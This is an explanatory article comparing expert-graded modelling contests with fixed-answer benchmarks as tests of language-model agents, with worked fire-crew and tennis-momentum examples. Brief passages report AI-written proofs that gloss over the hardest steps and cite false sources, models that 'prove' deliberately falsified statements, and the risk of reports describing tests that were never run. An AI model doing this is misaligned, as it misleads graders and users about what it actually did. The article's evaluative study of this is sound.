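# Expert-graded modelling contests and fixed-answer benchmarks as tests of large language models

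## What a modelling contest asks and what a fixed-answer benchmark asks

Mathematical modelling means describing a real situation in mathematics to calculate the answer to a question about it, such as how fast an epidemic will spread or where a city should station its ambulances. In a modelling contest, teams of students get a loosely stated problem and a few days to build a model, compute results and write a report, which experienced judges grade. Since 2025, researchers have given contest problems to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to test their abilities.

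Researchers more often test a large language model's mathematics with a fixed-answer benchmark, a set of questions that each have one stored correct answer. They mark the model's answer by comparing it with the stored one. Several research groups argue that modelling contests demand more than this. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "more" means and on what each kind of test gives the solver.

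### Two problems

*MM-Agent* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows the two kinds of problem side by side. The problem on the left is a pair of equations, x + y = 6 and x + 2y = 10, whose only solution is x = 2 and y = 4. A short program can mark the answer without any record of how the solver reached it, so a lucky guess earns the same mark as a careful derivation.

The example on the right is managing a forest fire. The drawing lists four possible jobs: allocating firefighting resources, planning evacuation routes, dispatching helicopters and scheduling deliveries of supplies. The solver must choose what to optimise, which could be the area burned, the danger to residents, the cost, or some mixture of these. The solver must also decide how the fire spreads and how much a crew or a helicopter achieves. Until these choices are made, there is no mathematical problem to solve. Liu, Yang and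 colleagues distinguish mathematical reasoning, which starts from a given formulation, from modelling, which has to produce one.

The pairing exaggerates the contrast. Two linear equations are school algebra, but a fixed-answer benchmark can also include questions that would take a professional mathematician days, because "fixed-answer" refers only to how the questions are marked. Such benchmarks can also involve some modelling, since a word problem with a stored answer still requires the solver to write the equations. But a word problem supplies facts chosen to lead to one answer, which the forest-fire task does not.

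### The contests

Three contests supply most of the problems. Two of them, the Mathematical Contest in Modeling (MCM) and the Interdisciplinary Contest in Modeling (ICM), run together each winter and usually count as one, the MCM/ICM. They are organised by COMAP, the Consortium for Mathematics and Its Applications, an American non-profit for mathematics education. The MCM began in 1985 with 70 to 90 teams a year and the ICM in 1999 with 40, according to COMAP's *MCM ICM InfoSession 1 2026*. COMAP's *2026 MCM/ICM Results Are In* (2026) lists 32,213 teams and 93,977 students, from 28 countries and regions, in the latest contest.

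A team of up to three undergraduates or school pupils chooses one of six problems. COMAP's *The Mathematical Contest in Modeling (MCM)* lists three types of problem for the MCM (continuous mathematics, discrete mathematics, and data) and three for the ICM (operations research and network science, sustainability, and policy). In 2026 the continuous problem was to predict how a smartphone's battery drains under different patterns of use. The discrete problem was to plan how to get building materials to a Moon colony of 100,000 people by space elevator or rocket. About two in five teams chose the data problem, on how a television competition should combine judges' scores with viewers' votes.

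COMAP's *MCM/ICM Contest Rules, Registration and Instructions* gave teams 99 hours, from 5 p.m. on Thursday 29 January to 8 p.m. on Monday 2 February 2026. They could use any book, website, data set or software, but could not consult anyone outside the team. Each team submits a single PDF in English of at most 25 pages, including references, appendices and any printed code. The first page is a summary. COMAP expects the rest to include a clear account of the variables, assumptions with reasons for them, the design of the model, a discussion of how to test it, its strengths and weaknesses, and explicit results. Tests of the model include sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the results change when an input or assumption changes. Some problems also require a document for a lay reader, such as the letter to a team's owners and managers in the 2026 problem on sports finance.

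Two of these rules matter for any comparison with software. COMAP does not accept data files or programs, so the judges never run a team's code and see only the parts shown in the report. Teams may also use language models if they declare this in an appended report, which does not count towards the 25 pages, so a recent award-winning paper may not be the work of students alone.

China's national undergraduate contest, the Contemporary Undergraduate Mathematical Contest in Modeling (CUMCM), is larger, with 54,257 teams from 1,606 colleges and universities in 2022 (China Daily, 2023). It takes place in September and is shorter, with a 74-hour window in 2024 according to the Jiangsu regional committee's notice, *江苏高校大学生数学建模竞赛报名通知* (2024). The China Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics organises it. The contest's charter, *全国大学生数学建模竞赛章程* (2019), describes the problems as simplified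 real ones that a student can attempt with basic university mathematics and no specialist knowledge. The charter also lists correct results among the main criteria for awards, whereas COMAP tells MCM/ICM teams that its judges look primarily at their thought processes, analysis and methods. The contests therefore differ in how open-ended they are. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the CUMCM as the contest that leans towards engineering and optimisation.

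The third is the China Postgraduate Mathematical Contest in Modeling (PMCM), for teams of exactly three master's or doctoral students. The organisers' invitation for 2026, 中国研究生数学建模竞赛 (2026), set the contest to run for 100 hours, from 8 a.m. on 23 September to noon on 27 September. Teams again submit a paper as a PDF. The problem statements run to several pages of text, formulas, figures and tables, and require more technical knowledge than the undergraduate ones. One problem involves tracking manoeuvring targets with several radars that report at different times.

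### Seven stages from problem to result

*How Far Are We?* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows modelling textbooks in dividing the work on such a problem into seven stages. Each stage can be illustrated with an invented example from the forest fire problem, in which a team picks the first of the four jobs, allocating resources, and has four crews to divide between two fires.

1. Problem identification is working out what the real task is for and what would count as success. The team concludes that it must place the crews where they limit the damage most, and that the history of fires in the region is only background.
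2. Problem formulation turns this understanding into a defined mathematical problem, with inputs, outputs and constraints. The inputs are the areas the two fires would burn if nobody fought them, 100 and 40 hectares. The outputs are two whole numbers, a crews for the large fire and b for the small one, with a + b = 4. The team decides to minimise the total area burned.
3. Assumption development means stating the simplifications that make the problem tractable, and justifying them. The team assumes that each crew halves the area its fire will burn, that the wind holds steady, and that crews stay where they are sent.
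4. In model construction the team writes down the mathematical structure that follows from the formulation and the assumptions. The area burned is 100/2^a + 40/2^b hectares.
5. Model solving is the choice and use of a method that gets an answer out of the model. With four crews there are only five possible splits, so the team can work out all of them. Three crews at the large fire and one at the small fire leave 32.5 hectares burned. An even split leaves 35, and the other splits are worse. For hundreds of crews the team could place them one at a time, each where it saves the most, and this gives the best split because every further crew at the same fire saves less than the one before.
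6. Code implementation puts the method into a program that runs and that somebody else could run again with the same result. The program has to read the fire data from a spreadsheet, cope with missing entries and keep hectares apart from square kilometres.
7. Result analysis is checking what came out, interpreting it and finding its limits. Suppose a crew removes only a quarter of the area, not half. Then all four crews belong at the large fire, though by a margin of less than one hectare. Or suppose the small fire threatens a village and the team counts each hectare there ten times over. The best split is then one crew at the large fire and three at the small one.

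After the last calculation, the team has to return to the second stage, because saving hectares was probably the wrong goal if people live next to one of the fires. Real modelling work loops back like this, and the numbering shows which stages depend on earlier ones more than it shows when each is done. The boundaries between stages are also partly a matter of convention. Liu, Yang and colleagues use four phases (analysis, modelling, computation and reporting), and the CUMCM charter lists improvement of the model as a separate item, which it is not in the seven stages.

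For the pair of equations, whoever set the question has already done the first four stages on this list. The solver starts at the fifth and needs no code, and the only result analysis is putting 2 and 4 back into the equations to see whether they fit.

### The systems under test and their marking

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue the text it receives. If that text is a question, the continuation is an answer. Computer code is also text, so the model can write programs, but by itself it cannot run them or open a spreadsheet. That is a severe handicap on a problem like the forest fire, as it would be for a student without a computer.

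Researchers therefore usually test agents. An agent is a language model together with software that carries out the commands the model writes. The software returns the result of each command, and the model uses it to choose the next step. This software is called a scaffold (Wu and colleagues write "harness"). It can be little more than a loop that passes commands to a computer, or it can organise the whole job. In *ModelingAgent*, Qian, Du and colleagues (2025) built a scaffold that divides the work as a student team does. It gives a language model four roles, each with its own instructions. The first role proposes approaches to the problem, the second searches for data, the third builds the mathematical model and runs the code, and the fourth writes the report. The roles share a memory, and another component criticises the drafts and returns them for revision. The scaffold of Liu, Yang and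 colleagues adds a library of about 98 modelling methods, from linear programming to statistical tests, from which the system retrieves candidates for each part of the problem.

Any result on a contest problem thus depends on both the model and the scaffold. To compare language models, Liu, Huang and colleagues kept the scaffold and the division into subtasks the same and changed only the model.

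A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, so that different systems, or the same system a year later, face the same test. Scoring is simple when each task has a stored answer. A 25-page report on a forest fire has no such answer, so it is usually scored with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Rubrics can be general or specific. Liu, Yang and colleagues score every report under the same four headings: analysis of the problem, rigour of the modelling, practicality and scientific soundness, and analysis of results and bias. Liu, Huang and colleagues write separate criteria for each subtask and stage. For the radar problem, one criterion at the assumption stage is whether the solution makes its assumptions about measurement noise explicit and acknowledges their limits. An equivalent criterion for the fire report would be whether it gives any reason to believe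 that one crew halves the area burned. The scorer may be a human expert or another language model, and much of the dispute over these tests is about how well a model can substitute for the expert.

### Why researchers turned to contests

Qian, Du and colleagues wrote in 2025 that language models were approaching saturation on standard mathematics benchmarks, meaning that the best systems answered nearly everything correctly, so their scores no longer distinguished them. They also objected that the questions were well-posed and came without context. In their view, a model that could compute an integral might still fail to model the spread of a disease when resources are short.

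Liu, Huang and colleagues object instead that benchmarks test reasoning, programming and writing separately, while practical work needs all of them on the same problem. Wu and colleagues add that benchmarks with closed-form answers measure deduction and leave out modelling. Both objections are about what a test covers, so they would hold even if no system had come near a perfect score on the old benchmarks.

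Contests were also convenient because COMAP keeps decades of problems in a public archive, and many of them have award-winning papers that can serve as a human standard. Liu, Yang and colleagues took 111 MCM/ICM problems from 2000 to 2025. Qian, Du and colleagues kept 68 from COMAP's contests, after discarding those that needed data a program could not obtain or physical steps such as measuring distances on a map. *Sci-Mind* (2026) reuses the 111 problems and adds 43 engineering tasks from the MCM/ICM, the CUMCM and another contest.

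The researchers, though, borrow mostly the problem statements. They set their own limits on time and tools, and they replace the contest's judges with their own grading procedure. Wu and colleagues also replace the report with one structured file of numbers. A system that scores well on "contest problems" may therefore not have done what a student team does, and the argument that contests are the harder test may apply to the original event but not to the benchmark made from it.

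## Four meanings of "a harder test"

People who call modelling contests a harder test than fixed-answer benchmarks may mean any of four things:

1. Systems score lower on contests.
2. Contests need more abilities at once.
3. Contests still separate strong systems after other tests have stopped doing so.
4. In a contest, a solver is less likely to reach a right result by a wrong route.

A test can have any one of these properties without the others, so each claim needs its own evidence. People often confuse these properties with a fifth, that contest reports are harder to mark. This makes more work for the examiner but may make no difference to the solver.

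### Lower scores

To confirm that systems score lower on contests, researchers would have to give the same systems both tests, with the same tools and budget, and mark the results on comparable scales. A score of 50% on a fixed-answer benchmark means that half the answers were right, but a stricter rubric would lower a contest score even if the task stayed the same. Liu and colleagues report typical scores of 2 to 3 out of 10 on code implementation and result analysis for models that are now well behind the best. Those scores mean little unless we know what a good human report would get under the same criteria.

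Low scores can also have causes unrelated to how demanding a task is. MathArena, a platform that runs language models on many mathematics contests, has had several such cases. Dekoninck, Vechev and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that the score of one model, DeepSeek-v3.2, on a set of programming problems rose from 25% to 50% when they raised the limit on tool uses from 20 to 200. They also built a benchmark from contest problems that the best models of August 2025 had failed. At a late stage it held 24 problems, and closer checking showed that half of them had a fault that made them unsolvable.

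A model can also score lower on a test that people would find much easier. Claude Opus 4.6 got a nearly perfect score on the 2026 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. It got 72% on Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest aimed mainly at younger pupils, in which many questions depend on a picture.

### More abilities at once

Qian and colleagues argue for this meaning with a table that compares their contest benchmark with 16 others on eight abilities, including tool use, mathematical modelling, domain expertise and creativity. Only their benchmark gets full marks on all eight. The AIME gets credit only for mathematical reasoning and domain expertise.

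The table records what the designers think each test requires, which is a reasonable start but not a measurement. Researchers could measure an ability's contribution by withdrawing web search or the ability to run code and seeing how far scores fall, or by giving the system a finished formulation and seeing how far they rise. If the score barely changes, that ability contributed little. A task may also require many abilities and still be easy. Booking a train journey, for example, takes reading, arithmetic, planning and the use of a website.

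The evidence is mixed on whether abilities rise together in language models, which would let a test of one serve as a test of all. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a general index and separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index in September 2026 but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The gap is small, but a contest problem needs both skills, so somebody choosing a system for one could not rely on a mathematics benchmark alone.

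### Separating strong systems

Discrimination is a test's power to separate stronger from weaker systems, and it differs from difficulty in a way that can be written down. To compare models that have not all taken the same tests, Dekoninck and colleagues use a standard formula from educational testing. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

p = σ(α(θ − d)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

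Here θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty and α is its discrimination. Suppose two models have abilities 1 and 2, and a question has difficulty 1.5. If α is 4, the weaker model succeeds 12% of the time and the stronger one 88%. If α is 0.5, they succeed 44% and 56% of the time. The average is 50% in both cases, so the two questions are equally difficult, but the one with the higher α separates the models much better. If the difficulty rises to 6 and α stays at 4, both models fail almost every time, so the question is useless for comparing them.

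*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, comes close to that last case. It tested five models on 68 unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. The other four solved none, so the test cannot rank them.

The more common problem is saturation, at the other end of the scale. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the best-known recent example. Epoch AI built it from problems that can take a specialist days. For each problem, the model submits a short program that returns its answer, and automatic marking gives it one point or none. The best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, according to an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). GPT-6 Astra had just solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's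 *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%. Between those dates, GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. Better questions therefore account for some of the rise, but they cannot account for most of it. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to score on, a perfect solver would have got about 62% on the old version, and the best model in July 2025 got about 5%.

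Contamination is the other obvious concern, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4. Epoch AI checked for it with GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Leaked answers would be expected to produce the opposite pattern, and the difference is not statistically significant.

Scores on expert-graded tests can approach the maximum as quickly as scores on fixed-answer tests. In *Proof or Bluff* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had human evaluators mark language models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), with two evaluators for every problem. The best model released before the contest scored just under 5%. Dekoninck and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 olympiad. The top score thus rose from almost zero to almost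 full marks in about a year, which is no slower than on Tier 4.

Some expert-graded tests still separate systems. In First Proof, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but not yet published. The third round (First Proof, 2026) tested five systems on ten problems. The best, ProofCouncil, solved nine, GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. ProofCouncil is a scaffold that runs on GPT-6 Astra, so the gap between nine and seven reflects the scaffold and the money it spent, $1,888 against $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

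For modelling contests, the claim needs evidence that the gap between two strong systems is wider than the gap between two runs of the same system, or between two markings of the same report. It also needs evidence that the ranking stays much the same on a fresh set of problems. The number of problems matters. A score of 97% on the AIME, from four runs through 30 problems, has a margin of error of about three points either way, so it cannot distinguish that model from one at 95%. Dekoninck and colleagues consider their proof contests, with 6 to 12 problems each, too small to rank models reliably. The contest benchmarks are larger, at 68 to 111 problems, but each mark is less certain.

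### Wrong routes to a good mark

Suppose a question asks for the largest number of regions formed inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of points marked on it. For one, two, three and four points, the answers are 1, 2, 4 and 8. A solver who assumes that the number doubles each time will correctly answer 16 for five points, but will answer 32 for six points, where the correct answer is 31. This solver would get full marks on a fixed-answer question about five points. A plausible pattern that happens to hold in the case being tested is a bigger worry than blind guessing, which succeeds once in a thousand tries on an AIME question.

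An audit would test the claim that contests are harder to pass by a wrong route. Experts would check the working in benchmark solutions that got full marks and count how many reached the answer by faulty reasoning. They would then do the same for highly graded contest reports, rerunning the code and checking whether the tests of the model took place as described. The claim is true if the share with faulty reasoning is lower among the contest reports than among the benchmark solutions.

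An expert who reads the working can catch the doubling error. But expert grading also gives the solver a new way to earn undeserved marks, by writing a persuasive account of bad work. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-written proofs tended to treat the routine parts in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the most difficult steps. Some proofs cited papers for results those papers did not contain. To test for this habit, MathArena's researchers alter a true statement from a recent paper so that it is false, then ask a model to prove it. A model passes if it declines or points out the error. GPT-5.5 scored 72%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 16% and Claude Opus 4.6 under 5%.

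These are proofs, where the whole argument is on the page and a specialist can find the gap. A modelling report omits most of the code and data, so its description can more easily differ from the work actually done. Contests may be the worse test in this respect.

A test can also be harder to mark. For the second round of First Proof, 30 experts graded 39 solutions, with at least two experts on each, and did most of the work at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the organisers have to repeat this effort for every new system. Marking by machine takes almost no effort, but errors still occur. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a fault in the grading program for one problem, after which Epoch AI had to re-mark earlier answers.

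None of this effort makes the task harder for the solver. Almost anyone can write a short poem about a lake, but ranking a thousand of them by merit would be very hard. Difficult marking may even reduce discrimination between models. Dekoninck and colleagues note that noise in the marking squeezes scores into a narrow range, so researchers need more samples to tell two models apart.

### The argument for contests

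The case for contests, most of which appears in the work of Liu and colleagues, does not rest on low scores. Its premises are these:

1. Solving a real problem requires choosing a model, executing it and checking it.
2. The mark for a fixed-answer item depends only on the final value of a formulation that the item supplies.
3. A contest report exposes the other steps to a grader.
4. Graders can tell good reports from bad ones.

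If all four hold, a contest score carries information about real problem-solving that a fixed-answer score lacks.

One objection to the first premise is that few people do the whole job, even though the whole job requires all these steps. In a hospital or an engineering firm, one person frames the question, another writes the code and a third checks it. A system that is excellent at solving models but poor at choosing them would be useful there, and a test of solving alone would measure what the organization needs from it. The premise is best read as a claim about systems that will work without anyone to frame the problem for them.

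The objection to the second meaning is that a final value can be good evidence about the steps behind it. Nobody gets the answer to a question that takes a specialist three days by luck, so a right answer on FrontierMath shows that a lot of correct work preceded it. But however hard the question is, whoever wrote it has already decided what to calculate, so a right answer doesn't show whether the solver would have made that decision well.

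A report shows the other steps only as its writer describes them. A language model, like a careless student team, can write that it tested its forest-fire model against past fires when it ran no such test. Judges who never run the code can do little more than check whether the numbers look plausible.

Whether graders can tell good reports from bad has to be tested, partly by measuring how far contest judges agree with one another. The judges may be rewarding presentation rather than quality. Qian and colleagues found that their system's work fooled human judges about who wrote it more than half the time, but this doesn't show that the judges couldn't tell whether the work was good. A more serious difficulty is that two referees who disagree about a proof can settle the matter by checking the disputed line, while two judges who disagree about whether an assumption in a forest-fire report is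 reasonable may have nothing comparable to check.

Even if every premise is true, the argument supports only two of the four meanings. It gives a reason to think that contests require more abilities at once and, if the graders are good enough, that it is harder to succeed by a wrong method. It gives no reason to expect that contests produce lower scores or distinguish better between strong systems.

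### Open-endedness and expert grading

Liu and colleagues recommend contests because the problems allow several valid approaches and because experts assess the solutions. These properties are separate, and tests exist with every combination of them.

| | Software marks the work | Experts mark the work |
|---|---|---|
| **One correct answer, or a claim to prove** | AIME: a whole number from 0 to 999 | Putnam and Miklós Schweitzer: written proofs |
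| **Several defensible solutions** | Machine-learning competitions: predictions scored on hidden data | Modelling contests: reports |

Machine-learning competitions only partly fit their place in the table. Entrants may use any method to build a program that predicts something, such as house prices, and the organisers compare the predictions with data they have kept back. The organisers have therefore fixed what counts as success, whereas a team in a modelling contest often has to decide that for itself.

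In late 2025, MathArena entered two university contests in which experts graded the solutions but the problems were not open-ended. The Miklós Schweitzer competition, for advanced undergraduates and early graduate students, has ten problems. Its organisers accepted one set of machine-written solutions and, to avoid bias, did not tell the jury where they came from. The Putnam competition, for North American undergraduates, has twelve problems. Its organisers accepted six sets of machine-written solutions. The graders knew that AI had written them, but not which model had written which set, and used the same rubrics as for the students.

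Dekoninck and colleagues report a best Putnam result of 86%, or about 103 points out of 120, for DeepSeek-v3.2-Speciale with a proof-writing scaffold. That would have put it among the top three contestants. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* reports that 4,329 students competed and that the highest individual score was 110. So a system can do extremely well before a human jury without choosing any modelling assumptions. The two entries cannot show whether telling the jury made a difference, because the contests and the problems were different. Testing that would require giving the same solutions to two juries and informing only one.

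The Putnam problems also show that the same problem can be marked in different ways. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how the company's system proved all twelve in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The system finished eight within the exam time. Software marked the same problems that the jury had marked, and this did not change how open-ended they were. The benchmark of Wu and colleagues makes a similar change to modelling contests by replacing the report with a file of numbers.

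### Hard problems with checkable answers

A problem can be extremely hard without being open-ended in the modelling sense. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His unit distance conjecture was that this number grows only barely faster than the number of points. An AI model from OpenAI disproved it in May 2026, after decades of papers and partial results. Adamczewski and Bloom count the disproof among the solutions that mark a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful mathematical research. The problem has no data to clean and no assumptions to defend, and its answer is one word, "false". A guess between true and false would have an even chance of being right, so mathematicians had to check the proof.

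The Jacobian conjecture is an even clearer case, because the answer is easy to check. It concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another. According to the conjecture, other polynomials can undo such a map if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume, is the same non-zero number everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. The counterexample was hard to find, but verifying it takes only routine algebra to calculate the determinant and confirm that two different points land in the same place.

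These are single successes, and nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to avoid this problem by fixing the list of 68 Erdős problems in advance. They allowed $300 and 72 hours for each attempt and accepted only proofs that passed a check in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, which may understate its mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and fail to express it in Lean. But the same model scored about 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. Software marked both tests, so expert judges and problems with several defensible answers can't explain the difference. A designer who only wants low scores can get them by choosing harder mathematics.

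## Problems with more than one defensible answer

A problem is open-ended if competent people can defend different models of it and different final answers. Applied strictly, this means that two experienced teams could read the question in the same way, have the same data, make no mistakes, and still reach different answers, with neither able to show that the other is wrong.

Researchers who test language models on contests use the idea more loosely. Liu and colleagues write in *MM-Agent* that modelling often has no single correct solution, which fits the definition. Qian and colleagues write that their benchmark allows several valid solutions and so captures the "ambiguity" of practical modelling. But an ambiguous question is not the same as an open-ended one, and people can disagree about an answer for other reasons.

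### What would end the disagreement

An ambiguous question has more than one reading. In "How many aces per game did the champion serve?", "per game" could refer to all the games in a tennis match or only to those in which the champion was serving. Each reading has one answer, so the person who asked can settle which answer is correct by saying which reading they meant.

When a problem lacks necessary data, the question is clear and has one answer, but the solver can't work it out. For example, a list of who won each point isn't enough to calculate the champion's pulse in the final set. People's estimates would differ until someone produced a recording of the pulse.

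Experts can also disagree for a long time about a hard question that has only one answer. Mathematicians could hold different opinions about Erdős's unit distance conjecture for 80 years, until a disproof in 2026 showed that those who believed it were wrong.

None of these remedies is enough for an open-ended problem, but real problems are often open-ended in some parts and merely short of data in others. The team in the forest-fire example assumed that each crew halves the area its fire will burn. This part was short of data, because good records of past fires could replace the assumption with a measurement. But the team could not learn from any record how many hectares of forest are worth one hectare of village, so that part of the problem is open-ended.

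The line between ambiguous and open-ended questions is the hardest to draw. In a well-known type of exercise in mathematics education, pupils judge which of several throws of marbles is the most scattered. In one throw, four marbles might land together and the fifth 10 cm away. In another, a group of three and a group of two might land 8 cm apart. The first throw is more scattered if pupils measure the longest distance between two marbles (10 cm against 8 cm), but the second is more scattered if they measure the average distance over all pairs (4.8 cm against 4 cm).

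The exercise is to invent a measure of how "scattered" the marbles are and give reasons for it. The word is vague, but the question differs from an ambiguous one because the teacher has no particular measure in mind that a pupil could ask about. Some reasons are better than others, depending on the purpose. For example, the longest distance between two marbles matters more to somebody who wants to cover them all with one plate.

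### Freedom of method and freedom of result

An open-ended problem must allow freedom of result, meaning that different assumptions can lead to different answers. When the forest-fire team lowered its estimate of what a crew achieves, the best way to divide the crews changed. The team also had freedom of method, since it could try every possible split or place the crews one at a time and get the same answer. Nearly every mathematics problem allows freedom of method, including the questions in fixed-answer benchmarks.

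Contest problems vary a good deal in how many defensible answers they allow, as two of the problems that Wu and colleagues gave to language models show. One, from the 2024 CUMCM, is about a traditional dance in which a long line of people carries a dragon made of benches along a curved path. Teams had to find how fast the head can move without any part of the dragon exceeding 2 metres per second. The geometry determines the answer, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 both got 1.246266 metres per second.

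The other problem, from the 2025 MCM, asks for a plan for sustainable tourism in Juneau, Alaska. The systems and the award-winning paper that Wu and colleagues used as a reference recommended quite different limits and fees:

| | Visitors per day | Fee per visitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20,000 | $20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 16,000 | $30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14,000 | $30 |
| Outstanding paper | 11,000 | $55 |

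Some of these plans may rest on poor modelling, but no one can tell from the numbers alone. The choice between them depends partly on how much the town's income matters compared with its residents' patience.

Even when a problem allows different results, not every answer is acceptable. Wu and colleagues consider a formulation defensible if its assumptions are explicit and its computation is credible. That seems too lenient, because a team could meet both conditions and still be wrong if its own data contradict an assumption. A defensible model's assumptions must also be consistent with the team's data. Some of the models in the best-documented case of disagreement between award-winning papers may not meet this requirement.

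### Does momentum exist in tennis?

Problem C of the 2024 MCM starts from the 2023 Wimbledon men's final, in which Carlos Alcaraz beat Novak Djokovic. COMAP's *Momentum in Tennis* (2024) describes the match's swings. Djokovic won the first set 6–1, lost the second in a tie-break and the third 6–1, won the fourth 6–3 and lost the fifth 6–4. People often attribute such swings to momentum, the idea that success in recent points makes a player more likely to win the next ones. The problem asks teams to assess the claim of a coach who doubts this and thinks the swings are random. According to COMAP's *2024 Mathematical Contest in Modeling (MCM) Press Release* (2024), 10,184 of the 18,525 teams in that year's MCM chose this problem.

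COMAP's *Problem C* (2024) came with a record of every point in the 31 men's matches after the second round, so the data were not the difficulty.

The serve complicates the obvious test of the coach's claim, which is to count how often players win a point after winning the previous one. One player serves for a whole game, then the other serves for the next, and at Wimbledon the server wins most of the points.

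A hypothetical player wins 65% of points on serve and 35% on return, regardless of who won the previous point, and so has no momentum. Out of 1,000 points, split evenly between serve and return, the player wins 325 on serve and 175 on return, or 50% overall.

Now take the point that follows each of those 500 wins, assuming that the same person is still serving. After the 325 wins on serve, the player wins 65% of the next points, which is about 211. After the 175 wins on return, the player wins 35% of the next points, which is about 61. Together that is 54.5% of 500. As a formula, the chance of winning a point after winning the last one is

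(0.65² + 0.35²) / (0.65 + 0.35) = 0.545.

The same reasoning gives 45.5% after a lost point. The player seems to do 9 percentage points better after a win than after a loss, and over several thousand points nobody would attribute a difference that large to chance. But the difference arises because a player who won the previous point was probably serving, not because the win helped.

A team can remove the illusion by analysing service and return points separately. The player wins 65% of points on serve and 35% on return, whether he or she won or lost the previous point. A team that ignores who is serving will therefore report momentum in the same match where a team that controls for the serve will report none.

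The size of the illusion also depends on which pairs of points a team counts. Leaving out the last point of each game, which has no next point in the same game, lowers the figure from 54.5% to about 53.5%. Also counting pairs that span two games lowers it to about 51%, because the serve changes between games. The illusion grows when the team counts longer runs. After three wins in a row on the same person's serve, the imaginary player would win the next point about 61% of the time.

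COMAP's *Problem C* tells teams that they "may wish to factor" the server's advantage into their model. This correction is optional under the rules, but a team that leaves it out can't assess the coach's claim.

Researchers outside the contest have studied the same tournament. *A novel methodological framework for analyzing the momentum effect in tennis singles* (2025) reports that momentum exists, based on how often players won after several successful points in a row. Such a count can be distorted by the serve illusion unless it treats service and return points separately. The paper also reports that its measures of momentum substantially improve predictions of who will win a point. An index built from recent play can improve predictions just by reflecting which player is better, so this result doesn't settle whether momentum exists.

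### Is the tennis problem open-ended at all?

If ignoring the serve is a mistake, the tennis question may have one right answer that some teams missed. It would then be hard, or only tricky, rather than open-ended.

This is probably true of part of the disagreement. But two careful teams could still differ after accounting for the serve, because they could define momentum as the effect of the last point, of the last ten points, or of an event such as winning a game on the opponent's serve. A player might show one of these effects and not the others.

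They would also have to decide how many matches to use. Suppose that a player really does win 67.5% of service points after a win and 62.5% after a loss, with a similar gap on return. A standard statistical test needs about 3,000 points for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. One match has a few hundred points. A team that studies the final could correctly report that it found no evidence of momentum, while a team that pools all 31 matches could correctly report that it did. (The second team would have another trap to avoid. Stronger players win more points, so in pooled data a win is also a clue that the player is the stronger one.)

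The problem is therefore open-ended in the strict sense, but less so than the range of submitted answers might suggest. When two award-winning teams disagree, they may have made different reasonable choices, or one may have made an error that the judges overlooked or forgave.

### How the Outstanding papers divided

COMAP gave its highest award, Outstanding, to 11 papers on the tennis problem. Wu and colleagues compared the conclusions of these papers for their benchmark, which scores a system's numbers against those in award-winning papers. Ten teams concluded that momentum is real, and one that it is not.

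The one exception was the paper that Wu and colleagues had first chosen as their reference. In COMAP's list of results, its entry number, 2401298, belongs to a team from Fudan University. The team won the contest's top award and a prize from the American Mathematical Society despite the paper's minority verdict.

Wu and colleagues now compare each system with all 11 papers and weight each paper equally. A system that finds momentum matches ten of them and scores 10/11, or 0.909. A system that finds none matches one and scores 1/11, or 0.091.

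Neither number measures the quality of the modelling. A system that answered "yes" without opening the data would score 0.909, and the prize-winning Fudan paper would score 0.091. If Wu and colleagues had used the Fudan paper as their only reference, the matching answer would have been "no", which they themselves give as an argument against relying on a single paper. The panel shows the disagreement, but it replaces one team's verdict with a majority vote, and there are several reasons to distrust this particular vote.

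The judges picked 11 papers out of more than 10,000 for the merits of the whole report, and the rest may have divided quite differently. The wording of the problem may also have encouraged teams to answer "yes", because its later parts required them to predict swings in a match, identify the factors behind them and advise coaches on how players should respond. A team that had just concluded that the swings were random would have found these parts awkward to write. Some of the ten teams may also have ignored the serve. Wu and colleagues say that the score reflects which valid statistical test a system chose, which is fair to teams that defined momentum differently but too generous to any team that left out the serve.

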